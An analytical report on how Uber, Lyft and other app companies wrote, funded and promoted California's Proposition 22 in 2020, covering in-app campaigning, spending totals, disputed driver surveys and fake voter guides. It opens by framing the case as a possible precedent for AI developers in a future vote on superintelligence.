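# Uber and Lyft's Proposition 22 campaign as a precedent for AI companies in popular votes

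## App companies, their users and the dispute over drivers' status before 2020

Proposition 22 is a law, passed by California's voters in November 2020, that keeps the drivers of Uber, Lyft and similar companies independent contractors. Independent contractors are legally self-employed and lack most of an employee's protections. The companies, which had millions of users, wrote the measure regulating them, spent over $200 million on it and campaigned for it inside their own apps. Developers of frontier AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have far more users. This report considers what they could do with that reach if the public ever voted on whether anyone may build superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

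### How a proposed law reaches the California ballot

A ballot measure is any question put to a popular vote. The legislature places some measures on the ballot. Others are initiatives, which are laws that anyone, including a company, can write and put to the electorate by gathering enough voters' signatures.

California has had the ballot initiative since 1911. *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025) describes the process. Proponents ask the state for an official title and summary, then have six months to collect signatures. A measure needs 546,651 signatures for the November 2026 ballot. The threshold is 5 percent of the vote in the last race for governor, so it changes every four years. A simple majority of voters can then pass the measure, and the governor cannot veto it.

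Two further rules matter to anyone with a large budget. If two conflicting measures both pass, the one with more votes becomes law, so a company that dislikes an initiative can write a milder one and run it alongside. For about a decade, proponents have also been able to withdraw an initiative before the election. The legislature added this option to allow for compromise, but it also lets a company use a qualified measure as a threat, offering to drop it in return for a statute.

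Most initiatives fail. According to Klaus and colleagues' December 2025 count, proponents had submitted 2,152 since the process began. About 19 percent gathered enough signatures, and only 35 percent of the 401 that reached the ballot passed. That makes about 140 laws, or one for every fifteen attempts. This average is a poor forecast for any single campaign because it covers a century of measures with and without money behind them. But it is consistent with a habit that Klaus and colleagues report from their polling. Voters find many initiatives hard to follow and look through the lists of supporters and opponents for someone they trust. If they are still in doubt, they vote No and keep the law as it is.

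Campaign professionals are familiar with this default to No. Experts cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Uber, Lyft push Prop. 22 message where you can’t escape it* also expected confused voters to lean towards No. Heavy spending does not always overcome this tendency. In 2010 the utility PG&E spent $46 million on an initiative to deter government-run power providers, and lost. The default helps a measure's opponents, while a company that asks for a Yes has to win over undecided voters. That difference matters when comparing the campaigns that Airbnb and Uber ran in 2015 and 2016.

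### From the SOPA protest to Austin

Uber, Lyft and Airbnb are platform companies, meaning that each is connected directly to a large base of registered users through an app or online service. User mobilisation is a platform company's use of its own product to get those users to vote, sign a petition or write to an official on its behalf. The tactic has older, offline versions. In 2004, according to the Los Angeles Times, Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger set up at a Costco store in Burbank to collect shoppers' signatures for an initiative on workers' compensation.

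The first very large case online came in January 2012, when Congress was considering two bills against copyright infringement, the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) and the PROTECT IP Act. Google blacked out its logo in protest (Freedman, 2022, *The Unstoppable App Campaign*), and the English Wikipedia closed for a day. Congress shelved both bills within the week. People saw the campaign on a page they already opened every day.

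Uber routinely enlisted its users in disputes with regulators. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) describes the early episodes. When Virginia's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered the company to stop operating, Uber sent all its users in the state the contact details of the official in charge. Hundreds of them wrote to him, and he spent the weekend answering. Uber also hired a team of lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary had told the department to leave the drivers alone. In Illinois, Uber used a splash screen in its app to ask riders to sign a petition urging the governor to veto a restrictive bill. The petition gained 25,000 signatures in the first hour, the governor vetoed the bill, and Uber's lobbyists then held off an attempt to override the veto. In Portland, Oregon, the company spent a day delivering free ice cream, which gave it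 a database of likely sympathisers. Because Uber also used lobbyists in Virginia and Illinois, its success there can't be attributed to the emails and petition alone.

The best-known episode took place in New York in 2015, when Mayor Bill de Blasio's administration backed a bill to temporarily cap the number of drivers that ride-hailing companies could add. Uber added a "de Blasio" feature to its app. Users who tried it saw either no cars or a 25-minute wait, then a prompt to email the mayor and the City Council. Barry and Pollman report that City Hall received over 20,000 emails in five days. Uber also offered free rides to anyone who would protest at City Hall. The administration dropped the plan soon afterwards.

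The empty map on the screen misrepresented the bill, which would have capped additional drivers and left existing ones on the road. Uber's victory was temporary, because the City Council passed a cap in August 2018. But other companies noticed that the mayor had given way within days even though he wanted the cap.

None of these fights went to a popular vote, but Airbnb's did. In November 2015 San Francisco voted on Proposition F, which would have limited short-term rentals to 75 nights a year, according to PBS NewsHour's *San Francisco voters reject proposal to restrict Airbnb* (2015). Airbnb spent $8.4 million against it. Supporters raised about $800,000, Hamilton and Romney report in *Measure To Restrict Airbnb Rentals Loses In San Francisco*. Billboards advertised the $12 million in hotel taxes the company had generated for the city. Airbnb's campaign relied on hosts and guests, and its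 more than 2,000 volunteers knocked on over 285,000 doors, more than twice the number of votes counted by the end of election night.

Proposition F lost by 55 percent to 45. Fortune (2015) estimated spending at more than $113 for each vote on Airbnb's side, but that figure is too high because the count was unfinished. Two days after the election, the broadcaster KQED reported that about 42,000 ballots still had to be counted.

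Airbnb called the result "a decisive victory for the middle class", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Airbnb-limiting law defeated in San Francisco*. The company's head of global policy spoke of a movement, and Airbnb announced that it would support clubs of hosts and guests in 100 American cities to campaign against local limits on renting. The victory was narrower than Airbnb's statement suggests, because San Francisco kept its existing limit of 90 days of rentals a year when owners were away from the property, as the R Street Institute's *Prop F fails, but news not all rosy for Airbnb* points out. The same election also gave progressives a one-seat majority on the city's Board of Supervisors, which R Street expected to be hostile to the company.

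Six months later Uber and Lyft attempted the harder task of repealing a city's rules by popular vote. Austin's city council had approved fingerprint-based background checks for ride-hailing drivers in December 2015. Ridesharing Works for Austin, a committee funded by the companies, circulated a petition and forced a vote on repeal, known as Proposition 1. Both companies vowed to stop operating in the city if they lost, according to the Austin Monitor's *Prop 1 ride-hailing measure is soundly defeated* (2016). CNNMoney (2016) describes voters being bombarded with mailers, advertisements, phone calls and text messages.

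The companies had far more money than their opponents. Quartz's *Uber and Lyft have finally lost a game of political hardball* puts the totals at $8.7 million for the companies and $132,000, from about 500 contributions, for their opponents, a ratio of about 66 to one. Fortune (2016) gives the companies' total as about $9 million, the ratio as 85 to one, and the amount per vote the companies received as more than $200. On May 7, 2016, the companies lost the vote by 56 percent to 44, with about 17 percent of eligible voters taking part. Both left the city, as they had said they would, and returned in 2017 after the Texas legislature replaced the cities' rules with a state law that did not require fingerprints.

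The companies lost despite having respectable arguments. A spokesman for their campaign told The Texas Tribune (2016) that fingerprint records can discriminate against people of colour and that too few drivers would sign up to meet demand. Opponents thought city-run checks were safer and regarded the campaign as bullying. David Butts, who led the opponents, is quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber and Lyft to leave Austin* as saying that Uber had wanted to make an example of Austin and that "Austin made Uber an example to the nation". Resentment of the campaign may help explain the loss. However, companies spent nearly the same sum in each of the two cities, and No won both times by ten points or a little more, even though the money supported No in only one of them. This is what one would expect if voters default to No, and it leaves less of the result to be explained by bullying.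 Low turnout may also have hurt the companies, since people who like cheap rides do not necessarily go out in May to vote for them. One election is not enough to separate these explanations.

That autumn, a few weeks before Californians voted on an initiative to require condoms in pornographic films, several pornography sites took a blunter approach and cut off their Californian users for a day. Voters rejected the measure, so the companies had again got the No vote they asked for. By the end of 2016, no platform company had won a Yes in any of these votes by mobilising its users.

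### Customers as constituents

*Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) gave this way of doing business its name, and defines it as going into a business whose plan depends to a significant degree on getting the law changed. Carmakers have long lobbied against emissions rules, but they didn't need to change the law to start making cars. Uber's service was of doubtful legality in most cities when it launched there.

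The draft describes how such a company enters a legal grey area and grows as fast as it can, so that by the time regulators are ready to act it has become "too big to ban". The company puts growth before profit. Uber cut fares so far that at times it effectively paid people to ride. Though this looks like foolish retailing, it makes good political sense because every new rider is someone who will complain when an official tries to take the service away. Large firms traditionally prefer to approach officials privately, but Barry and Pollman observe that these companies often do better by making the issue as public as possible and then confronting officials with the service's popularity. David Plouffe, Uber's political strategist, compared customers to campaign volunteers.

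The draft dates from two months before the Austin vote, and most of its examples are victories. One exception is a 2015 initiative to legalise marijuana in Ohio, which failed after a group of investors called ResponsibleOhio spent over $20 million on it. The initiative would also have given the group's backers the exclusive right to grow marijuana for recreational use.

Culpepper and Thelen (2019), in *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, ask why politicians give way to these companies so easily, a question Barry and Pollman mostly leave alone. Political scientists had usually explained business power by firms' lobbying and donations, or by politicians' fear that firms would take their investment and jobs elsewhere. Neither explanation fits Google or Facebook very well, since both employ relatively few people and nobody expects them to stop promoting their services because of a new rule. Culpepper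 and Thelen attribute these companies' influence to "platform power". A large enough platform company has the tacit allegiance of consumers who have built it into their daily lives, and officials anticipate how those consumers would react to anyone who took it away. Much of this happens without any campaign. Amazon and Uber have customers who both love them and depend on them, whereas U.S. Steel's customers only depended on it and Lego's only love it.

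The more useful half of the theory is about when the alliance between users and platform breaks. Culpepper and Thelen expect this to happen when an issue sets the users' interests against the company's, or when events make users think as citizens first. People are both citizens and consumers, and which role they have in mind affects what they want. In an experiment in Japan that Culpepper and Thelen cite, reminding people of their role as consumers raised support for free trade by up to 9 percent. Their main examples of the alliance breaking concern privacy. After Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that intelligence agencies were collecting data from the big platforms' servers, the European Parliament's draft privacy law, until then a matter for lobbyists, became much stricter. After the 2018 Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook's handling of personal data, California passed a privacy law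 within a week of its drafting.

Platform power was too recent to test systematically, as Culpepper and Thelen admit, and it is easy to fit cases to a theory of this kind afterwards. The voters of Austin may have been thinking as citizens about safety and about companies that issue ultimatums, or they may have voted No because people tend to vote No. Thelen gave a cleaner example in an interview with the political science site Good Authority during the 2020 campaign. Danish unions had fought Uber by appealing to people as taxpayers and citizens with a stake in fair competition, and had done very well. She added that American unions are weak, so few organisations in the United States can make such an appeal. She also said that Uber had "pioneered and perfected" the mobilising of users.

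### Dynamex, AB 5 and the cost of an employee

The fight that became Proposition 22 began with a courier firm. Dynamex made same-day deliveries and had treated its drivers as employees until 2004, when it turned all of them into independent contractors to cut costs. From then on the drivers supplied their own vehicles and paid for fuel, tolls, maintenance, insurance and taxes. They sued, on the ground that the company had misclassified them. In 2018, as Freedman relates, the California Supreme Court sided with the drivers and adopted what lawyers call the ABC test. A worker counts as an employee unless the company can prove three things:

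- (A) the worker is free from the company's control and direction, both in the contract and in fact;
- (B) the work lies outside the usual course of the company's business;
- (C) the worker customarily runs an independently established trade, occupation or business.

If a company fails any part of the test, the worker is an employee. Part B is hard for Uber to meet because its drivers provide the rides its customers pay for. In 2019 the legislature wrote the test into statute with Assembly Bill 5 (AB 5).

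Employees in California have a right to a minimum wage, workers' compensation, paid sick leave, paid family leave and unemployment insurance. According to estimates given by Freedman, treating drivers as contractors had saved Uber and Lyft $413 million in payments to the state's unemployment fund alone, and compliance could cost Uber up to $500 million a year. DoorDash, the food-delivery company, told the Securities and Exchange Commission that reclassification would harm its business, financial condition and results. Freedman, a critic of the companies, writes that they saw AB 5 as close to a death sentence for a model that relied on cheap labour. The companies would have described it differently, but they agreed on how serious the threat was.

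In public, the companies talked about flexibility, arguing that AB 5 would force drivers to work set shifts and mandatory hours. Critics replied that nothing in employment law stops a company from letting its employees choose their own hours. The law does allow this, but a company that owes employees a wage for every hour they are logged in has a reason to limit those hours that it does not have with contractors. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2020), which advises the state legislature, told voters that drivers would gain overtime pay, breaks and paid sick leave as employees but would have less choice about when, where and how much to work.

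Uber, Lyft and DoorDash each put $30 million into a campaign for an initiative that would exempt them from AB 5. They did so nineteen days before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill.

### The text they filed

The campaign later circulated an annotated copy of the measure, the *Protect App-Based Drivers and Services Act* (2021). Its central provision, section 7451, makes a driver an independent contractor, regardless of any other law, if the company meets four conditions. The company may not set the hours during which a driver must be logged in or require the driver to accept any particular request. It must leave drivers free to work for competing apps, except in the middle of a job, and to take any other lawful work. Once this was law, Uber and Lyft no longer had to satisfy the ABC test. The rest of the measure contains what the companies offered in return for freedom from AB 5, which would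 have been hard to justify to voters on its own.

The largest item is an earnings guarantee. If a driver's earnings, excluding tips, fall below a floor in any pay period of at most 14 days, the company pays the difference. The floor is 120 percent of the state or local minimum wage for all "engaged time", plus 30 cents for each mile driven in that time. The mileage rate rises with inflation after 2021.

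The value of the earnings guarantee depends mostly on the definition of engaged time, which runs from when a driver accepts a request to when the driver completes it. It excludes time spent waiting for the next request and time on a job after the customer has cancelled it. Suppose the minimum wage is $15 and a driver is logged in for ten hours, six of them engaged. At 120 percent of the minimum wage, the driver is guaranteed $18 for each engaged hour, or $108, leaving mileage aside. An employee would be due $150 for the same ten hours. Before car costs, the guarantee matches or exceeds the ordinary minimum wage only for drivers who are engaged for at least five-sixths of the time they are logged in. The companies pay nothing towards car costs for miles driven between jobs.

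The measure contains no reason for leaving waiting time out, but the four conditions suggest one. Drivers may have several apps open at once and may turn down any request, so a company that paid for waiting time might be paying someone who was waiting for a rival's customer or was not really working. This is a fair point, but the drafters solved much the same problem for the accident insurance that companies must provide. It covers drivers whenever they are online, including while they wait, unless they are on a job for another app or busy with personal affairs. The drafters could have written a similar rule for pay, though it would have cost a great deal more.

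The same definition applies to the health stipend. A driver who averages at least 25 engaged hours a week for one company over a quarter receives the full amount, which is 82 percent of the average premium for a basic ("bronze") plan on the state's insurance exchange, or $367 a month on average according to the campaign's notes. A driver who averages at least 15 hours but fewer than 25 receives half, and one who averages fewer than 15 receives nothing. Each company counts only the hours on its own platform, so someone who averages 14 engaged hours a week on Uber and 14 on Lyft gets no stipend from either. A company may also ask for proof that the driver is the subscriber of a health plan not provided by an employer, Medicare or Medicaid.

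Several clauses of Proposition 22 protect its exchange of contractor status for benefits. A conflicting measure on the same ballot would be entirely void if it won fewer votes. Cities and counties would lose the power to make new rules on drivers' pay, scheduling and benefits. If the governor and the attorney general both declined to defend the law in court, the attorney general would have to appoint independent counsel at the state's expense. The whole measure would also be void if a court struck down any part of section 7451, which sets drivers' contractor status. A successful challenge to that status would therefore also end drivers' stipend and earnings floor.

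The strictest of these protections limits amendment. California's legislature cannot change an initiative that voters have passed unless the initiative allows it. Proposition 22 allows only changes that further its purposes and pass each house by a seven-eighths vote. That means 70 of the 80 Assembly members and 35 of the 40 senators, so six senators could block any change. The measure also states that no amendment of section 7451 can further its purposes, which prevents the legislature from changing drivers' contractor status. It counts as an amendment any law that would let an organisation represent drivers in dealings over pay or conditions, so a union bill would also need seven-eighths (an appeals court severed that requirement in 2023, according to Ballotpedia). The amendment rule applies from October 29, 2019, about a year before the vote, to cover any law the legislature might pass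 in the meantime.

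## The 2020 campaign in advertisements, in the apps and among drivers

The companies filed this text on October 29, 2019, a year before the vote. By the next day they had contributed $110 million to support it. The California Secretary of State's *Proposition 022* (2020) lists $30 million each from Uber, Lyft and DoorDash, and $10 million each from the delivery companies Instacart and Postmates.

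Uber, Lyft and DoorDash had announced their $90 million at the end of August 2019, before the legislature passed AB 5, when the money was still a bargaining tool. A Lyft spokesman said the company was still trying to reach a deal and would otherwise go to the voters, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 22, App-Based Drivers as Contractors and Labor Policies Initiative (2020)*. A few union representatives had met the companies that spring and summer. Lorena Gonzalez, the Assembly member who wrote AB 5, calls those talks "a waste of time" in the Los Angeles Times' *In Prop. 22, app-based companies ask voters*. Lawmakers amended the bill half a dozen times so that other occupations could keep contractor status, but made no change for the app companies. Brandon Castillo, a spokesman for the companies' campaign, then promised to "spend what it takes to win".

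### Who paid, and when

The next large contributions came on September 4, 2020, when Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and Instacart each gave another $17.5 million. From the reports available that day, Ballotpedia's *With funding from Uber, Lyft, and Doordash, campaign behind California Proposition 22* (2020) put the Yes side at $181.4 million, about 38 times the No side's $4.8 million. Labour unions paid for nearly all of the No campaign, but most of their money arrived after that date, in gifts of no more than $1 million each. By October 14, when many Californians already had their ballots, the California Secretary of State (2020) counted $188.9 million in favour and $15.9 million against.

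Published totals differ mainly because people counted on different dates. Some of the larger ones also combine both sides, such as the $224.3 million in the Los Angeles Times' *Billions have been spent on California’s ballot measure battles* (2020). On election night, Ballotpedia's *California voters approve Prop 22, define rideshare drivers as independent contractors* (2020) listed $202.9 million for the measure and $19.7 million against. Ballotpedia's final figures are $205,369,249 for and $18,883,768 against. The No total fell, so corrections to the filings probably also explain part of the difference.

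The final figures are the ones to use. They cover all the cash and non-cash contributions that the committees on each side reported, but not the companies' other spending, such as on lawyers. By these figures, the Yes side received almost 11 times as much money as its opponents. The Los Angeles Times and Freedman give a ratio of 12 to one, based on an earlier and lower figure for the unions.

| Company | Cash | Non-cash | Total |
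|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | $51.25 million | $8.28 million | $59.53 million |
| DoorDash | $51.25 million | $0.82 million | $52.07 million |
| Lyft | $47.50 million | $1.46 million | $48.96 million |
| Instacart | $31.25 million | $0.35 million | $31.60 million |
| Postmates | $11.50 million | $1.83 million | $13.33 million |

These are Ballotpedia's figures, and they add up to about $0.1 million more than its total for the committees. Uber and DoorDash gave exactly the same amount of cash, which suggests the companies had agreed how to split the cost. Uber stands out only for its non-cash contributions, which were ten times DoorDash's. For the opposition, the Los Angeles Times counted about $5 million from the Service Employees International Union, $4.2 million from the United Food and Commercial Workers, $2.4 million from the Teamsters and $2.3 million from the California Labor Federation.

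No California initiative campaign had ever raised as much. But because the state is large, the total comes to about $21 per Yes vote, roughly a tenth of what Uber and Lyft had spent per vote when they lost in Austin.

The campaign spent about $65 million, a third of all its cash, on television and radio, according to Stecker in *Uber, Lyft Push the Boundaries of Future Political Campaigning*. It spent far less online. By early October it had spent $1.9 million on 238 Google advertisements and a little over $4 million on Facebook. Many of the television spots showed drivers explaining why they needed flexible work, and others dealt with what customers stood to lose. Thad Kousser, a political scientist, summed up the pitch to customers in Bloomberg Government's *Stoking of Pre-Uber ‘Dark Ages’ Drives California Ballot Message* as a return to "the dark ages of having to call a cab". The pollster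 Mark DiCamillo thought the volume of Yes advertising made it hard for some other measures' campaigns to reach voters in the last weeks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How Uber and Lyft persuaded California to vote their way* (2020).

According to campaign filings cited in KQED's *Prop. 22 Explained*, the campaign gave $2 million to the California Republican Party and hired MB Public Affairs, a firm known for its work with tobacco companies. KQED also reports that the campaign's consultants made personal and intrusive attacks on academic critics such as the law professor Veena Dubal. By mid-September the campaign had bought digital advertising worth almost $48,000 in the Sacramento Bee, about $36,000 in the San Francisco Chronicle and $13,500 in the San Diego Union-Tribune. The Chronicle and the Union-Tribune endorsed the measure without mentioning the money, which KQED presents as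 a conflict of interest. The two papers should have disclosed it. But the Bee, which received the most, told its readers to vote No, so the advertising did not reliably buy support.

### The court order and the threat to shut down

While the campaign was raising this money, Uber and Lyft were losing in court. In May 2020, during the pandemic, tens of thousands of their drivers were seeking unemployment benefits, although the companies had never paid into the state's unemployment fund. California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, and several city attorneys sued both companies for misclassifying drivers. On August 10, a San Francisco judge ordered Uber and Lyft to comply with AB 5 and treat their drivers as employees.

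Both companies said they could not change their businesses fast enough and would shut down in California indefinitely unless a court postponed the order. An appeals court granted a temporary stay at the last moment, so they kept operating. On October 22 the appeals court upheld the order, with 30 days to comply. Election day fell within those 30 days, so the stay had in effect left the question to the voters. If Proposition 22 passed, the companies could keep using contractors. If it failed, they would have to start employing drivers within weeks unless they won a further appeal.

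People disagree about how seriously to take the threat. A Los Angeles Times columnist (2020) thought the companies' talk of leaving California was best regarded as a bluff. Uber and Lyft had carried out the same threat in Austin, but giving up one city costs much less than giving up California. A temporary shutdown is more believable than a permanent one, because no company can put a very large workforce on a payroll in a few days. But the companies had known about the ABC test since 2018, and AB 5 had been in force since January. They were short of time in August partly because they had spent those earlier months trying to change the law.

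The order still helped the campaign, because the companies could now point to it when they warned that a No vote would disrupt the service. Until August, that warning had been their own prediction. Stecker describes a campaign television advertisement warning that a No vote could shut down ride-hailing and food delivery in the state.

### What riders saw on their phones

In-app campaigning means showing political messages to users or workers inside a company's product. Uber had done this in New York in 2015 with its "de Blasio" feature. In 2020 it campaigned in its app for weeks, using a series of screens.

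The screen that drew the most attention was a pop-up about Proposition 22, which Californians saw around the beginning of October when they opened the Uber app to order a ride. In it Uber warned that if the measure failed, prices and waiting times were likely to rise substantially and "most drivers will lose their jobs", according to a screenshot that Freedman describes. Users had to tap "confirm" to get past the message and order the ride.

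Some riders thought Uber was making them agree with its message. One complained on Twitter of having to "confirm" that their politics were acceptable before they could use the service. Uber told the Los Angeles Times that the button was not meant to express support and was the one everybody taps to confirm a ride. The company then changed the wording to "continue to ride". Its explanation is plausible, and tapping the button did not commit anyone to a vote, but "confirm" under a contested political claim reads like assent. The new wording fixed that problem, but riders still had to dismiss the message before they could order a car.

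The pop-up included the words "paid for by Uber" in small grey print. California's campaign regulator, the Fair Political Practices Commission, would not discuss the case during the election, but its spokesman said that political advertising that properly discloses its sponsor is probably in compliance. Opponents filed a complaint arguing that the disclosure was inadequate.

Other screens were about drivers rather than prices. In one, Uber wrote that drivers and delivery people "deserve more" and that 72 percent of them supported the measure. In another, it called Proposition 22 "progress" and promised guaranteed earnings and a health stipend. Lyft called the measure "the way forward" and warned that without it drivers would be "forced to become employees".

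Uber also sent push notifications. One on October 6 asked users to vote early, the week the state was mailing ballots to 21 million registered voters. Another advertised the endorsement of Mothers Against Drunk Driving. One customer told The Markup (*Gig-Worker-Based Tech Companies Are Throwing Everything at a California Election*, 2020) that a notification had stayed locked on his home screen for a while. Another received his in Dublin, though he had not been to California since 2018. The companies also sent emails, which one recipient told Marketplace (2020) came daily.

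The warnings to riders had some basis. Employees cost more than contractors, so higher fares were a reasonable forecast. The campaign cited a study, which it described as independent, that predicted fare rises of 26 to 100 percent, average waits of 14 minutes instead of seven, and the loss of 80 to 90 percent of drivers' jobs. Uber also wrote that most drivers would lose their jobs, but this forecast is harder to assess because it depended partly on how the companies chose to respond to the law. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said that under an employment model the company would have full-time jobs for only a small fraction of its drivers, but AB 5 did not require those jobs to be full-time.

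The promise to drivers was more misleading. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley's Labor Center estimated that the guaranteed floor came to $5.64 an hour after accounting for waiting time and wear on the car, when the state's minimum wage was $13. Uber and Lyft disputed this and commissioned a study that put earnings at $25 to $27 an hour. The two figures are not directly comparable, since a driver can earn well above the floor, but the floor is the relevant figure for judging Uber's advertised claim of "guaranteed earnings".

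Freedman calls the apps closed worlds of information, in which users see only what the company chooses and have no search bar to check it with. This goes too far, because every user had a web browser on the same phone. His argument is stronger when applied to the opposing campaign. The unions could buy the television slot after a Yes advertisement if they had the money, but they could not buy a reply inside Uber's app at any price.

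### Putting a price on the access

Uber and Lyft treated their emails and in-app messages as in-kind contributions, which are non-cash gifts that the donor reports at an estimated value. On September 17 Uber reported giving a "consumer email list" worth $693,000. It also reported $135,000 of employees' time for July and August. The Los Angeles Times found that by October 6 Uber had made about $3.5 million in non-cash gifts, Postmates $1.4 million and Lyft $1 million, while DoorDash and Instacart had given about $330,000 between them. Uber's non-cash gifts were about 2 percent of the $186.2 million contributed to the campaign by then, and those of all five companies were a little over 3 percent.

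Those October figures leave out much of the effort. Uber's non-cash gifts rose from $3.5 million to $8.3 million by the end of the campaign, so more than half of their value came in the last four weeks, while people were voting. Even then, non-cash gifts from all the companies made up only 6 percent of the final total.

Accounts of the email list appear to conflict. Geoff Vetter, the campaign's spokesman, told The Markup that no platform company had given the campaign customer lists or consumer information. Both accounts would be true if Uber kept the addresses, sent the campaign's emails itself and reported the use of the list as a gift. That may be what happened, but neither Uber nor the campaign seems to have explained the discrepancy.

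These values probably understate what the access was worth. Campaigns buy and rent email lists, so these have a market price. If Uber's list covered the 1.3 million Californians who, by Freedman's figures, used Uber for rides, the company valued each address at about 53 cents. The screen customers see before they can order a ride has no market price because nobody sells it. A company can report what it cost to write and send a message, but that is very little. Bob Stern, a former general counsel of the Fair Political Practices Commission, told Stecker that notifications were much cheaper than post or television. The cost of sending them is a poor measure of their value because a rival campaign could not buy the same access at any price.

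People also see these messages, whereas they skip commercials and throw away leaflets. Melissa Michelson, a political scientist at Menlo College, said that people are much more likely to glance at a notification than at an email, and Uber's pop-up required at least a tap. Freedman adds that the setting is persuasive because someone who reads about a threat to the service while trying to use it already has a reason to care. He doesn't measure this effect, but advertisers pay more to reach people when they want something.

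The value of these messages was also limited, because some recipients, like the man in Dublin, could not vote in California, and others would have voted Yes anyway. Besides its riders, Uber had just over a million food-delivery customers in the state. Even if the two groups had not overlapped and everyone in them had voted, they would have made up about 14 percent of the 17 million people who voted on the measure. Annoying customers also harms a company in ways that campaign filings don't record. Stern said he would not have been happy to get such a message, because his relationship with the company was a business one, not a political one.

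Uber had already disclosed in its privacy policy that it might send users communications about elections, ballots and referenda related to its services. DoorDash's policy referred only vaguely to promotions and other communications of interest. A lawyer The Markup consulted thought such messages were legal under California's new privacy act as long as a company disclosed the practice. Adam Schwartz, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that people give a company their details to get a service, and that the company should not reuse them for political advertising.

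### Drivers as audience and as messengers

Drivers saw the campaign in the app they used for work. In September Hector Castellanos, a full-time driver, began to see a box headed "Prop 22 is progress" in Uber's driver app. He could close it by choosing "Yes on Prop 22" or "Okay", but there was no "No" button. He told KQED that he was seeing the box 25 or 30 times a day. Castellanos opposed the measure. Some years earlier he had injured his shoulder in an accident while driving for Lyft and had spent eight months off work without workers' compensation.

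Uber replied that the box should have appeared only once, when a driver went offline, and that it had since made the message more informational and added a way to close it. Both accounts may be accurate, because drivers who work for several companies log off whenever they switch between apps, and the box could have reappeared each time. Lyft and Postmates instead put their messages in a "newsroom" section of their driver apps, which one Postmates driver told The Markup was easy to ignore.

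At the same time, Uber was telling riders that their drivers supported Proposition 22 and encouraging them to talk about it. Jerome Gage, a Lyft driver who campaigned against the measure, said he tried to avoid politics with customers, but passengers got into his car assuming he supported it.

The delivery companies put campaign messages on customers' orders. Instacart supplied one Bay Area store with Yes stickers for its workers to put in orders. It said this was voluntary, and stopped after complaints online. DoorDash offered restaurants takeaway bags printed with the campaign's slogan, which couriers carried to customers' doors. It first said it had sent out more than 4 million bags, but later corrected this to 4 million requested and about 150,000 sent. Uber also emailed its office staff, with some messages coming from its chief legal officer, Tony West, and offered them signs, decals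 and free T-shirts.

California's labour code forbids employers to control or direct their employees' political activities. David Levine, a law professor, thought the companies might be breaking it. William Gould, a law professor at Stanford, called what they were doing compelled speech. The companies answered that the code didn't protect drivers because they were contractors. If that was right, Uber was free to press its drivers to support a measure meant to keep them contractors. Shortly before the election, some drivers sued Uber over the messages.

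Many drivers took part willingly. The campaign said that more than 120,000 had signed up to support it and that drivers were helping to phone and text voters. In an account of its victory, it gave much of the credit to making drivers "the focus and face" of its advertising. This approach depended on voters believing that drivers wanted the measure.

### Where the 72 percent came from

Uber told riders and reporters that 72 percent of drivers supported Proposition 22. The number matches a survey by the public-relations firm Edelman, and KQED obtained a screenshot of the survey. Before asking drivers whether they supported the measure, Edelman showed them a favourable passage about it from an article on the technology site TechCrunch. After reading the passage, 72 percent said they were in favour. Uber (2021), a company post from six months after the vote, still presents the figure as a finding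 about California's drivers and does not mention the passage.

Other surveys put support about ten points lower. The Rideshare Guy, a blog for drivers, polled its readers in early October. According to the campaign's website, Protect Drivers and Services, 60.2 percent of the Californian drivers who answered supported the measure, 23.6 percent opposed it and the rest were undecided. In another poll the campaign publicised, Protect Drivers and Services' *62% of California Rideshare and Delivery Drivers Plan to Vote “Yes”* (2020), only 14 percent opposed it.

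The campaign's second slogan was that drivers preferred to be contractors "by a 4 to 1 margin". KQED traces the equivalent claim, four out of five, to The Rideshare Guy. HuffPost traces the ratio to an online survey, commissioned by Lyft, of people who called themselves independent contractors. Only 9 percent of them said they were gig workers. If HuffPost is right, the figure describes contractors in general and is weak evidence of what drivers preferred.

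Most of these surveys share some weaknesses. The Rideshare Guy could not be sure that its respondents were typical drivers, or even drivers. In an August survey, Lyft asked drivers whether "the freedom of being an independent contractor" outweighed the benefits of employment, a wording that assumes employees have less freedom. Juliet Schor, a sociologist at Boston College who studies gig work, points out that the surveys left out everyone who had tried the work and quit. They also gave someone who drove a few hours a week the same weight as someone who drove fifty.

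That last point could change the result, because someone who drives occasional evenings would gain little from sick pay and lose a lot from fixed shifts, while a full-time driver may gain a lot and lose little. The two sides disagreed about which kind of driver was typical. In the official voter guide, the Yes campaign stated that over 80 percent of drivers worked less than 20 hours a week. Its opponents cited a University of California study in which more than 70 percent of Uber and Lyft drivers worked at least 30 hours a week.

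Freedman also doubts the 72 percent figure, because drivers may have feared retaliation if they gave Uber the wrong answer. Fear might affect a survey that drivers associated with Uber, but it hardly explains a 60 percent result on an independent blog. Associated Press reporters who spoke to drivers at Los Angeles airport also found a majority in favour. Most active drivers probably did support Proposition 22, but nobody had shown that the share was 72 percent.

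Drivers could also want to be contractors without wanting this law. Schor's team interviewed hundreds of gig workers and found that they consistently wanted to control their own time and to earn enough to pay their bills and buy insurance. Noemi Torres, who had driven near Los Angeles for seven years, opposed the measure. She told KQED that she wanted to be an independent contractor but that Uber did not treat her like one. Dave Thomasson, another driver, wanted flexibility along with benefits and protections, and voted Yes because he thought Proposition 22 would provide them.

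### Voter guides and endorsements

The campaign also targeted voters who rely on endorsements from people or groups they trust. In the autumn of 2020, voters in southern California received leaflets by post that looked like recommendations from political groups, but the groups named on them did not exist. One leaflet was titled "Feel the Bern, Progressive Voter Guide", and others were presented as coming from a women's council or a Latino organisation. Each recommended a list of candidates and positions on ballot measures, including a Yes vote on Proposition 22.

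"Feel the Bern" was a slogan of Senator Bernie Sanders's campaign, but Sanders opposed the measure. On October 12 he called the mailer "a lie" and asked Uber and Lyft to denounce it. Some of the guides also recommended Joe Biden for president, though Biden and the California Democratic Party opposed Proposition 22 too. The Hill's *Democrats accuse tech companies of deceitful tactics* (2020) reports that, according to state records, the campaign paid on August 28 for places in a "progressive slate" ($20,000), a "California Latino voter guide" ($48,750) and a "California voter guide" ($60,000).

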